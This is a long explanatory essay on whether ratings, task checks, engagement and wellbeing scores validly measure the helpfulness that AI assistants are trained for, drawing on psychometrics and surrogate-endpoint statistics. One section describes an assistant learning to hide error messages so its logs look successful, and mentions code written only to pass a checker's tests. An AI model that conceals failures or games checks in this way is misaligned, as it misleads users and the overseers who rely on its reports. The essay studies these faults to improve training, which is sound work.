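# Construct validity of the outcome measures used to train helpful assistants

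## What the measures are and what it means for one to be valid

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that generate text, which their makers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The makers usually call the quality they want from this training helpfulness. No one can measure helpfulness directly, so training relies on things that people can observe and count, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, a program that passes its tests, or a return visit the next day. Psychologists had the same problem with anxiety and intelligence. They call the quality behind the number a construct and the number a measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting scores on the measure as amounts of the construct.

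Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how much notice she has to give before moving out. It confidently answers thirty days, and she clicks the thumbs-up. A week later her landlord points to a clause in the lease that requires sixty. Her click sincerely reflected that the reply was quick, readable and reassuring, but it could not reflect whether the reply was right, because she couldn't tell yet. A better reply would have asked what her lease said, though that might have annoyed her a little. If the company adds her click to a training set with many thousands of others, it will slightly push the next version of the assistant towards similar replies.

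### From a response to a reward

The usual way to turn such judgments into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes two steps. Engineers first fit a reward model to crowdworkers' choices between pairs of responses. The reward model is a second network that takes in text and outputs a single number, called the reward signal. Engineers then adjust the assistant so that its responses get high numbers from the reward model. After the first step, no human judgment enters the process unless engineers collect more.

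The choices come in several forms, and Lambert gives examples in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF. Raters for Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one answer. The public site Chatbot Arena let visitors declare a tie, ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side, and many products offer only a thumbs up or down. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs and reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected". A rater who found one answer far better then contributes the same data as a rater who found it barely better.

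A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp is the exponential function. With rewards of 2 and 1 this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73: raters should pick A roughly 73 times in 100. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that raters really made come out as probable as possible. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Rewards of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, so the scale has no zero point, and a high reward means only that raters would tend to prefer this response to the alternatives. All of the alternatives may be poor. "Thirty days" could win its comparison handsomely against a reply that rambled.

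The reward model also predicts raters' choices imperfectly. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human choices, excluding ties. The better one, a proprietary model, picked the human winner in 74 percent of 195 coding pairs and 87.5 percent of 120 mathematics pairs. A public reward model scored 57 and 71 percent, where guessing would give 50. Lambert calls this kind of accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because predicting raters' choices well is not the same as producing a good assistant.

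When a result can be checked, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests, engineers can reward it directly, without raters. When no answer is correct, they rely on human preference. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* gives the example of choosing the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude and one from ChatGPT. The tenant's question doesn't fit neatly into either case, because it has a right answer but the raters can't check it without seeing the lease.

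### Four families of measure

The measures that companies and researchers use, or have proposed, fall into four families.

| Measure | Who supplies it | When it arrives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating: a judgment of a response or conversation | The user or a paid rater | During the conversation or just after | Errors the person cannot yet see, and everything that happens later |
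| Task completion: whether the requested work got done | An automatic test, a checker or the user | When the work is finished, often within minutes | Faults the test does not cover, and whether the request was a wise one |
| Engagement: time spent, messages sent, return visits | The company's usage logs | Within hours for messages, over weeks for return visits | Why the person stayed or came back |
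| Later wellbeing: life satisfaction, mood, loneliness and the like | The user, through a questionnaire known as a wellbeing scale | Weeks or months afterwards | Which conversation, if any, made the difference |

Suppose the tenant had also asked for a letter giving notice, and the assistant had written one that gave a month too little. Her rating is positive. A checker that looks for a dated and properly addressed letter passes it. Engagement rises because she comes back to ask what to do about the landlord, so the error produces two conversations instead of one. A wellbeing scale the month after might pick up the strain of paying an extra month's rent, but her score would also reflect her new job, her sleep and whatever else happened that month.

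So three of the four measures would count this conversation as a success, and the fourth might well fail to detect the failure. The rating and the letter check came too early or covered too little. Engagement has a deeper problem, because it is unclear from the start whether more of it is good or bad. People return to an assistant that serves them well, but also to one that left the job half done. Later wellbeing is closest to user welfare, meaning how well things go for the user after the conversation, including outcomes the user did not foresee. But it is slow and noisy, which is why a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for a late one, is attractive.

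### Evidence that a score means what it should

The obvious way to find out whether a thumbs-up measures helpfulness is to compare it with helpfulness itself. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with qualities that can't be checked so directly. An employer who wants a test to predict some result on the job can check the test against that result, and need not care what else it measures, but nobody has a comparable record of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl argued that construct validation is necessary whenever no available criterion is fully adequate to define the quality being measured.

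Cronbach and Meehl's worked example is a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when the students are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then add imaginary findings one at a time. Scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They have almost no relation to social class or vocational aim, although a measure of ambition should be related to both. Together, these findings fit a theory of anxiety better than a theory of ambition, though no single one is decisive. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations a nomological network.

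A network for "helpful" would predict that responses users rate as helpful more often pass a fact check, and that their users more often finish what they set out to do. Ratings should fall when someone inserts an error into an otherwise identical reply, and should stay the same when someone changes only how certain the reply sounds. A correlation between users' ratings and experts' grades would support the measure's validity, but it might also arise because both groups like fluent prose. Inserting an error is a better test because the error would not change the ratings if they reflected only fluency.

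Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put rough bounds on the irrelevant variation in a test's scores. If a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with such knowledge, then at least 0.40 squared, or 16 percent, of the reliable variation is irrelevant. The same calculation would apply to a correlation of 0.40 between ratings and response length, but only if length is no part of helpfulness. That is disputable, since some answers are long because they contain what the user needs, and the calculation can't be used to identify them.

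Cronbach and Meehl also insisted on a harder requirement, which is that a test cannot be validated publicly unless the people concerned accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the second can conclude from the same evidence that a test works and the first that it fails. The word "helpful" already has this problem. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater can be perfectly consistent, but they are measuring different constructs under one label, and averaging their scores does not measure any of them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues think the problem is small when one response is plainly better than the other. That seems right, and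 such cases make up a good deal of everyday rating work.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the search for patterns in correlations into a procedure. Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same quality. Discriminant evidence shows that measures of different qualities don't agree too closely. Researchers need both because every score reflects the method of measurement as well as the quality being measured. Campbell and Fiske reprinted 1934 data on schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, nearly as high as the correlation of about 0.80 between repeated ratings of the same quality. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates were apparently recording a general impression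 of each child, which would have been much the same whatever quality they were asked to rate.

A form that asks raters to score accuracy, clarity and helpfulness on one screen is prone to the same halo effect. To check for it, an investigator could have users score exchanges for both helpfulness and pleasantness, then have specialists score the same exchanges on both without seeing the users' scores. The users' helpfulness scores should agree more closely with the specialists' helpfulness scores than with the users' own pleasantness scores. If they do not, the users have mostly reported whether they enjoyed the exchange. Having the same users repeat their ratings would not reveal this, because scores distorted by a halo effect can be very consistent. Repetition tests the measure's reliability, which is how far it yields the same score when the same thing is measured again.

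Rating data seldom include a second method of measurement. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) relates automatically scored features of chatbot responses to the ratings that crowdworkers gave after short conversations. It identifies independent annotation, blind to those ratings, as the way to establish how well the features capture factual correctness. In that dataset, ratings of the responses that people chose also cluster near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to tell a good answer from a very good one.

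### Consequences, and the objection from causes

Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, widened the idea again in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. A thumbs-up might be good evidence that a user liked the tone but poor evidence that the user got sound advice, so no one can judge its validity until they state what they want to conclude from it.

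Messick named two ways a score can misrepresent a construct. In construct underrepresentation, the measure is too narrow and misses part of the construct, as the tenant's click missed accuracy. In construct-irrelevant variance, something outside the construct affects the score, as a confident tone may have affected the tenant's. One form of construct-irrelevant variance is irrelevant easiness, where clues in a task let people score well without the ability being measured. A close parallel in task completion is a program written to pass only the specific tests that a checker runs.

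He then divided the evidence into six aspects, each of which applies to "helpful". The content aspect concerns whether the prompts that raters see resemble what people bring to assistants, including leases. The substantive aspect concerns whether raters look anything up or rely on impressions. The structural aspect concerns how the parts combine into a score. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things a reward model compresses into one number, and in a single total, charm can offset a falsehood. Generalizability concerns whether scores keep their meaning across tasks, occasions and groups of people. For groups, this is called measurement invariance, which means that people in different groups who hold the same view of the construct give the same scores. The external aspect covers the correlations that Campbell and Fiske wanted.

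The sixth aspect, consequences, is contested and easily overstated. Messick held that harm counts against a measure's validity only when it comes from one of the two faults above. If people lose money on advice that raters approved without checking, the measure is at fault. If an accurate measure shows that an assistant serves speakers of one language badly, and the company responds by dropping the language, the resulting harm does not make the measure less valid. Consequences matter more than usual for assistants because the purpose of the score is to change how the assistant affects people.

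Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected most of this framework. They argued that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In their view, validity does not depend on correlations with other measures, and researchers should study how the attribute produces the score.

This requirement is strict. The tenant's loss came a week after her click, so it cannot have caused the click. No rating given on the spot can measure later welfare in this sense, although a table of correlations can hide this. At best, the rating responds to features of the reply that later affect her welfare, such as accuracy, and it responds to accuracy only if the rater can detect it. A rating may still predict welfare quite well, as a surrogate, but prediction is weaker than measurement and fails more easily.

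The causal account also requires helpfulness to be a single attribute, and perhaps it isn't. Borsboom and Wijsen (2017), in *Psychology's atomic bomb*, discuss a similar case in PISA, the international comparison of school students, which is meant to measure preparedness for life. They doubt that preparedness for life causes anyone to work out how many bookshelves a carpenter can make from a pile of panels and screws. The items are a mixed set that somebody judged relevant, and the total is an index that people constructed. If a helpfulness score is like that, its validity depends partly on who chose the components and their weights, and a company cannot settle that by collecting more ratings.

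The broader definition of validity, in the tradition of Cronbach, Meehl and Messick, is more workable for judging reward signals because it allows for degrees of validity and for constructs with several parts. The causal question from Borsboom and colleagues is still worth asking: which features of a response change its score? Training will reinforce the features that raise the score, whether or not anyone has identified them.

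### Why training asks more of a measure than evaluation does

Training uses a measure to shape the responses a model will produce, whereas an evaluator uses it only to compare existing ones. Borsboom and Wijsen describe a slow version of this shaping in schools, where countries have reportedly reformed their curricula in the light of PISA results, which may narrow teaching towards what PISA covers. Reinforcement learning is like coaching a pupil solely to raise a test score. Cronbach and Meehl, borrowing from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, use the effects of coaching to judge a test's validity. The test has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, and poor validity if it improves only their scores.

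Ratings can predict accuracy well across ordinary responses but become a poor guide to it when used to train an assistant. Suppose a rating is the sum of accuracy and confident tone, and that across ordinary responses the two vary independently and by equal amounts. Ratings then correlate with accuracy at about 0.71, which most test designers would consider good, and a response rated one point above average is, on average, half a point more accurate. If an assistant is then trained on these ratings, and its tone shifts nine times as readily as its accuracy, nine tenths of every gain in rating comes from tone. Each one-point gain in rating therefore brings a tenth of a point of accuracy, rather than the half point that the earlier correlation would suggest. Where tone and accuracy conflict, as when the honest reply is a request to see the lease, ratings can rise while accuracy falls.

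Random error largely averages out over many thousands of comparisons, but consistent bias remains, and Lambert warns that over-optimisation amplifies such biases from the data into the model's behaviour. The reward model adds its own errors, because training can lead the assistant to produce kinds of response that no rater saw, for which the predicted score is a guess. A validity study of responses from before training therefore does not show that the measure is valid for those produced afterwards. Someone has to check the new responses by a method other than the one that supplied the reward.

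## Theory: when an early measure can stand in for a later outcome

A cancer trial that waits for deaths can take many years, so medical researchers often judge a drug by a surrogate, a measure that changes sooner, such as the size of a tumor. Statisticians have worked out when a result on a surrogate also holds for the outcome that matters. Their work applies fairly directly to AI assistants. Here the treatment is a change in the assistant's training, the surrogate is a rating given on the spot, and the outcome is the user's welfare some months later.

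### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed reserving the word "surrogate" for measures that meet a strict condition: a test for an effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. In practice this means that once researchers know the surrogate, the treatment tells them nothing more about the outcome. With T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and W for later welfare, the condition is

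P(W | S, T) = P(W | S)

where the vertical bar means "given". Imagine two tenants who both gave five stars to advice about their leases, one using the old version of an assistant and the other a retrained version. If the criterion holds, knowing who used which version is no help in predicting how either of them will fare. If tenants with the new version tend to fare worse at the same rating, the retraining has affected them by some route that the rating missed.

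Few measures meet this condition, and Molenberghs (2002) points out that the criteria for it are not straightforward to verify. Checking them requires data on the later outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. It also requires showing that an effect is absent, and a trial that finds no leftover effect may have been too small to detect one. Molenberghs adds that the practical version of the criteria is equivalent to Prentice's definition only for outcomes with two values, such as alive or dead.

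### Why correlation is not enough

A rating can correlate well with later welfare and still be a poor surrogate for it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a user's satisfaction with a response is S = q + a, where q is how correct the response is and a is how agreeable. The user's later welfare is W = 2q − a. Correctness matters more later than it does at the time, while agreeableness raises satisfaction now but lowers welfare later, as praise for a bad business plan might. Across ordinary responses, q and a vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 1.

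The covariance of S and W is then 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. The variance of S is 4 + 1 = 5 and that of W is 4 × 4 + 1 = 17, so the correlation is 7 / √(5 × 17), or 0.76, which most analysts would welcome. Each extra point of satisfaction goes with 7/5, or 1.4, extra points of welfare.

Now suppose training raises only a, by 3. Satisfaction rises by 3, and the analyst forecasts a welfare gain of 4.2, but welfare falls by 3. Among users who give the same rating, those with the retrained assistant are on average 7.2 points worse off than those with the old one, so Prentice's criterion fails.

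Users end up worse off here because agreeableness itself harms them, whereas in the earlier example of accuracy and confident tone, accuracy still rose a little as the ratings rose. Real training would probably raise both qualities. If q rises by x and a by y, welfare changes by 2x − y, so users are worse off whenever agreeableness accounts for more than two thirds of the gain in satisfaction.

The correlation of 0.76 also depends on the set of responses, and it is high because correctness varies so much among them. If assistants improved until nearly all their responses were about equally correct, and the standard deviation of q fell to 0.5, the correlation would be −0.32, even with the same formulas for S and W.

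In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. According to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), this can happen even when raising the surrogate improves the outcome on average.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger. The first is whether the treatment might harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as agreeableness does above. The second is whether the surrogate and the outcome might be correlated only because something else causes both. For example, cheerful people may rate assistants generously and also do well in life, in which case the correlation is not evidence about the assistant. The third is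 whether the treatment might change the surrogate in some people while the surrogate affects the outcome in others.

A numerical example illustrates the last of these. Half of an assistant's users chat for fun, and their ratings don't affect their welfare. The other half ask about leases and medicines. They rate a response highly when it is thorough enough to act on, so each extra rating point brings them one extra point of welfare. After retraining, the assistant gives breezier replies. The first group's ratings rise by 2 and the second group's fall by 1. The average rating rises by half a point, and each extra rating point improves welfare by half a point on average, yet average welfare falls by half a point. This happens even though ratings and welfare have no hidden common cause and retraining affects welfare only through ratings.

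*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox: people with higher surrogate values are more likely to have good outcomes, the treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upward, and the treatment does no harm among people with the same surrogate value. A company can check the second condition from its own ratings, but the other two require data on later welfare. Some people can be harmed even when the average effect is favorable, and *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work from 2021 that bounds the share of individuals who are harmed despite a good surrogate result.

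### Combining several early measures

If one early measure misses part of the effect, several together may miss less. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, turned this idea into a method that uses two datasets. The first comes from an experiment in which researchers know who got the treatment and have the early measures, but must still wait for the later outcome. The second comes from ordinary records that include the early measures and the later outcome but not who got the treatment. Researchers use the second dataset to fit a formula that predicts the later outcome from the early measures and people's background characteristics. They then compute this prediction, called the surrogate index, for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated and untreated averages.

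The comparison equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: within the experiment, treated and untreated people are alike apart from the treatment, once researchers allow for background characteristics. Random assignment secures this.
- *Surrogacy*: Prentice's criterion holds for the early measures taken together.
- *Comparability*: people with the same early measures and background have the same spread of outcomes in both sets of data.

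Athey and colleagues prove that no pattern in two data sets of this form could show these assumptions to be false. Researchers can test them only by obtaining the long-term outcomes.

An extra measure can improve the forecast in the satisfaction example. Suppose a company also has a perfect fact check F, equal to q. Then W = 3F − S exactly, so satisfaction has a negative weight in the index because, among equally correct responses, the more pleasing one does more harm. When training raises only a by 3, the index correctly falls by 3. A more realistic fact check has errors. If these have a standard deviation of 1, F still correlates with correctness at 0.89, but the best-fitting index becomes S/3 + 4F/3. For the same training, this index forecasts a welfare gain of 1, when welfare actually falls by 3. That is closer than the forecast of 4.2 from satisfaction alone, but even this modest error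 in the fact check is enough to give the forecast the wrong sign.

Athey and colleagues similarly warn that clicks may predict purchases well for informative advertisements but not at all for clickbait, which attracts clicks without creating any interest in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a measure would reduce the bias, though not necessarily remove it.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. In Riverside, officials had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group, and records cover the next nine years. Over those 36 quarters, the program raised employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set the long-term Riverside data aside and built an index from data on 13,725 people at three other sites. Using the index, they estimated an effect of 1.1 points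 from one quarter of early data and 6.1 points from six quarters. Assuming that the effect over the first six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the program's benefit faded.

This is an impressive match, but most of the estimate's precision came from the surrogacy assumption. Without that assumption, the same data were compatible with any effect from an 18.6-point loss to a 12.4-point gain. When Athey and colleagues brought back the withheld data, surrogacy passed the test with six quarters of early measures. Comparability failed, though by only about one percentage point.

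The early measures also had an advantage over ratings because the six quarters of employment they covered were part of the 36-quarter average they were meant to predict. A thumbs-up is not an early measurement of the user's welfare. The closest equivalent for an assistant would be using a wellbeing score after two weeks to predict one after nine months.

An early measure can also fail as a surrogate when hidden causes affect both it and the later outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this can happen even when the treatment affects the later outcome only through the early measures, and both that paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develop corrections. Companies that run online services are familiar with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026)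 reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who give free time as an example. People with plenty of it use a service more this week and also next year, whatever the company does. In a 21-month advertising experiment on Pandora, an internet radio service, methods based on ordinary usage records were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

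### Users who do more than they want to

The surrogate theory does not explain why an early measure and a later outcome would diverge. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a precise explanation for engagement. It begins with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The well-meaning host might conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest is hoping that someone will move the bowl. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise assume a platform that aims only to benefit its users but can observe only what they do.

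In the model, a user goes through items one at a time. Each is worth v on average and costs c, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the user's considered self remains interested with probability s. Once that interest ends, further items are worth nothing, but the user may not stop at once, because after each item there is a probability m that impulse carries the user on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call m "moreishness". The expected length of a session, L, and its expected net benefit, B, are

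L = 1/(1 − s) + m/(1 − m)

B = (v − c)/(1 − s) − mc/(1 − m)

The first term in each formula covers the stretch the user wants, and the second covers the overrun, during which the user loses c on each item and gains nothing. If B would be negative, the user foresees this and stays away.

With v = 2, c = 1 and s = 0.8, the wanted stretch lasts five items on average. Raising moreishness alone gives these results:

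| Moreishness (m) | Expected items used | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As moreishness increases, use doubles while the benefit falls to zero, and then the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximizes use leaves the user with zero benefit. If the platform had instead improved its content so that s rose to 0.9, with no moreishness, expected use would also be ten items, but the benefit would be 10. Session length therefore can't distinguish the two cases. In the intermediate case, where content becomes both more valuable and more moreish, use and benefit rise together up to a point and then diverge.

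Users can change what an algorithm recommends by turning items down, but this takes effort, which *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) quantifies. If a tempting item holds a user for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four, an algorithm that maximizes time spent will keep recommending the tempting item until the user accepts it less than 40 percent of the time.

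It is debatable how far this model applies to assistants. It describes a feed, in which the next item is already there, whereas an assistant's user usually has to think of something to ask. That effort should keep m low for someone fixing a spreadsheet, but it may not keep m as low for someone who talks to an assistant late at night for company, especially if each reply ends with an inviting question. The model also treats the considered self's preferences as the real ones. Not everyone will accept this, because people who plan to work all evening are sometimes right to give up.

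In the model, the considered self decides whether to come back, so a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session. But a return visit shows only that the user expects to be no worse off for coming back, and it doesn't show this if the user returns out of habit.

### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) deals with ratings made with missing information. An assistant now often reads web pages that the user never opens, or runs commands whose results go into a log. A rater then judges the work by guessing, from what is visible, what probably happened.

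The main example is an assistant that has to install two pieces of software. The second installation may fail and print an error, but the assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. A rater who sees a log without errors can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the second installation. A rater who rarely suspects that errors are being hidden will prefer the log without errors, and training then teaches the assistant to hide them.

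In a second, opposite example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and a suspicious rater takes silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job. The assistant learns to produce a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read, because the log proves that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and neither requires any intention from the assistant.

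Their central theorem covers cases where the behavior that is truly best differs from the behavior that looks best to raters. In those cases, training on the raters' choices produces at least one of the two faults. For example, suppose the best way of doing a job is worth 10 but looks worth 8, because raters can't see some of the good work. Training finds another way that is worth 7 but looks worth 9. The raters' estimate has gone from 2 too low to 2 too high. That shift of 4 can come only from raters overrating the work more, underrating it less, or both. Overrating it more is deceptive inflation, and underrating it less is overjustification because the real value has dropped.

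The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to what they believe, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the optimum. Lang and colleagues regard their model of raters as optimistic, since real people are less consistent. But the raters in the model also don't know how the assistant tends to behave. If they knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, the problem would disappear. Real raters are somewhere in between. They can learn to distrust a log that looks too clean, but more distrust also makes overjustification more likely.

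The experiments use simulated raters and only a handful of possible actions, so they illustrate the theorem but do not show how often the faults occur in practice. When Lang and colleagues built the raters' beliefs into the training procedure, the procedure found the best behavior in three of four cases. In the fourth, the raters' choices were consistent with more than one set of underlying values, and more data of the same kind could not have shown which set was right.

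Raters also have to guess how advice will turn out, and the assistant's own words shape that guess. For this reason, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried showing raters simulated consequences of the advice before they rated it.

### Why delayed outcomes are hard to train on

The obvious alternative to an unreliable early measure is to train on the later outcome itself. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for doing more of this and explain why it is difficult. Reinforcement learning has to identify which of many actions produced a reward (the credit-assignment problem). When rewards are late, rare and noisy, training tends to follow whatever denser signal is available, such as engagement or ratings.

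A user might have 100 conversations with an assistant over three months and then fill in one wellbeing questionnaire. The company would get 100 ratings, each for a particular response, but only one wellbeing score, which would reflect all the conversations together and whatever else happened in the user's life.

Averaging over many users helps, but detecting a small effect still requires a very large sample. Suppose a change in the assistant improves wellbeing by 0.02 standard deviations, which is small but would matter across millions of people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, a company would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to answer the questionnaire. That sample is for a single comparison between two versions of the assistant. Reinforcement learning requires enormous numbers of comparisons between individual responses,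 whose separate effects are much smaller.

If a company waits three months to measure an outcome, it may have replaced the model by then, so the result describes a system that no one uses any more. Sigerson and colleagues list evolving treatments of this kind among the open problems in long experiments. People also drop out, and those who stopped using the assistant because it served them badly may be the least likely to answer. A company can still check a finished model against later outcomes, because that requires one comparison rather than the great many that training requires.

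### Cases from medicine and teaching

So far the argument rests on invented numbers and simplified models. Researchers in medicine and education have tested several early measures against later outcomes in real people.

Patients who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats, and those who have more of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether this saved lives. The investigators first gave patients the drugs to see whether they suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate. By March 1989 they had tested 2,309 people this way, and the drugs had worked in 1,727. The investigators randomly assigned only those patients, so everyone in the main trial had extra beats that a drug could suppress.

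Of these patients, 755 received one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. After an average of ten months, 43 patients on the drugs had died of disturbed heart rhythm (arrhythmia), compared with 16 on the placebo. Another 17 on the drugs and 5 on the placebo had died of other cardiac causes. The investigators stopped the two drugs early. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the case as its leading example of the paradox. Two of VanderWeele's questions would have given reason for concern. The drugs could themselves trigger fatal rhythms, a direct harm that bypassed the surrogate. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress also turned out to be at lower risk of dying from arrhythmia, so good survival after successful suppression would have made the drugs look better than they were.

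The main objection is that people have read too much into CAST. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* notes that about eight in ten of its patients enrolled soon after a heart attack, and that only 19 percent had their arteries reopened by catheter and another 19 percent by bypass surgery. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that guidelines wrongly extended the result to different heart conditions. Both have a point about flecainide, but CAST's result held up better as evidence against the surrogate. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early, in part because more patients died on the drug, even though it suppressed the extra beats. Amiodarone, which works differently, later suppressed arrhythmias in patients with heart failure without clearly reducing sudden deaths, which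 came to 15 percent over two years compared with 19 percent on placebo. The surrogate therefore misled doctors about several drugs, but the size and direction of the error varied by drug. Developers of an assistant should likewise expect a rating to be a fair guide to some kinds of training change and a poor guide to others.

Student evaluations of professors are a closer parallel to user ratings. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in required courses. All sections of a course share a syllabus and an exam, and students must later take more advanced courses in the same subjects. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to receive better evaluations, but those students then did worse in the advanced courses. Students of less experienced professors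 tended to do better in the introductory course and worse in the advanced ones than students of more experienced professors.

Although the exam was objective and marked to a common standard, it failed here as the evaluations did, because it rewarded teaching whose effects did not last. Replacing ratings with checks of whether the task was completed would therefore not fully solve the problem if the later outcome is what the user has learned.

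This is one unusual college, and the effects were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised introductory scores by only about 0.05 standard deviations. But because students were randomly assigned to professors and took common exams, the results can't be explained by strong students choosing popular teachers or by lenient marking raising evaluations. *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014), which also used random assignment, found that students at Bocconi University in Milan also gave lower ratings to professors who prepared them better for later courses.

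The evidence on patient satisfaction is weaker, though people quote it more often. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults, with death records for 36,428 of them. The most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26 percent higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 53 percent), and their total health spending was 8.8 percent higher. One interpretation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs that do them no good.

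But the study was observational, so illness could explain the association. Seriously ill people may see more of their doctors, receive more attention and rate them more warmly, and then die of their illness. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic diseases, self-rated health and earlier use of care, and the association grew stronger when they left out the sickest patients. These are reasonable checks, but survey answers are a crude record of how ill someone is and could have missed illness that explains the association. The study shows that high satisfaction doesn't guarantee good outcomes, but it doesn't show that pleasing patients causes their deaths.

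These cases became famous because they are surprising, so they are a poor guide to how often early measures mislead. Online companies have a broader record, since some run more than 10,000 experiments a year. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought it rare for an effect to change direction between the short and the long run. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared 14-day forecasts at Netflix with results after 63 days, and the statistical conclusions agreed about 95 percent of the time. But in one analysis the forecasts identified only 79 percent of the changes that the 63-day results would have justified launching, and in another only 65 percent.

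This is evidence against assuming that every surrogate is misleading, but it has limits. The long-run outcomes were mostly business results such as continued use, and the early measure was usually the same quantity at an earlier date. Companies also tend to stop experiments that start badly, so few of those have long-run results. Changes to the quality of content, on social media and elsewhere, were one of the main settings where reversals did occur, and training an assistant mostly changes the quality of its content. Microsoft's search engine Bing once deliberately showed some users less relevant results. Those users put more effort into refining their searches for the same task, which would look like higher engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

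One workshop participant also described how a surrogate can stop working once a company starts to aim at it. Use after seven days might predict use after sixty days across many past experiments. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seventh day, the early figure rises but no longer predicts later use as it did before.

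## Rating data: do ratings record stable judgments of helpfulness?

A rating can predict how a user will fare later only if it records something stable about the response. If the same person would score the same response 90 one day and 40 another, the score depends mostly on the day. Researchers can check for this by having people rate the same response twice, but public rating datasets seldom include repeat ratings.

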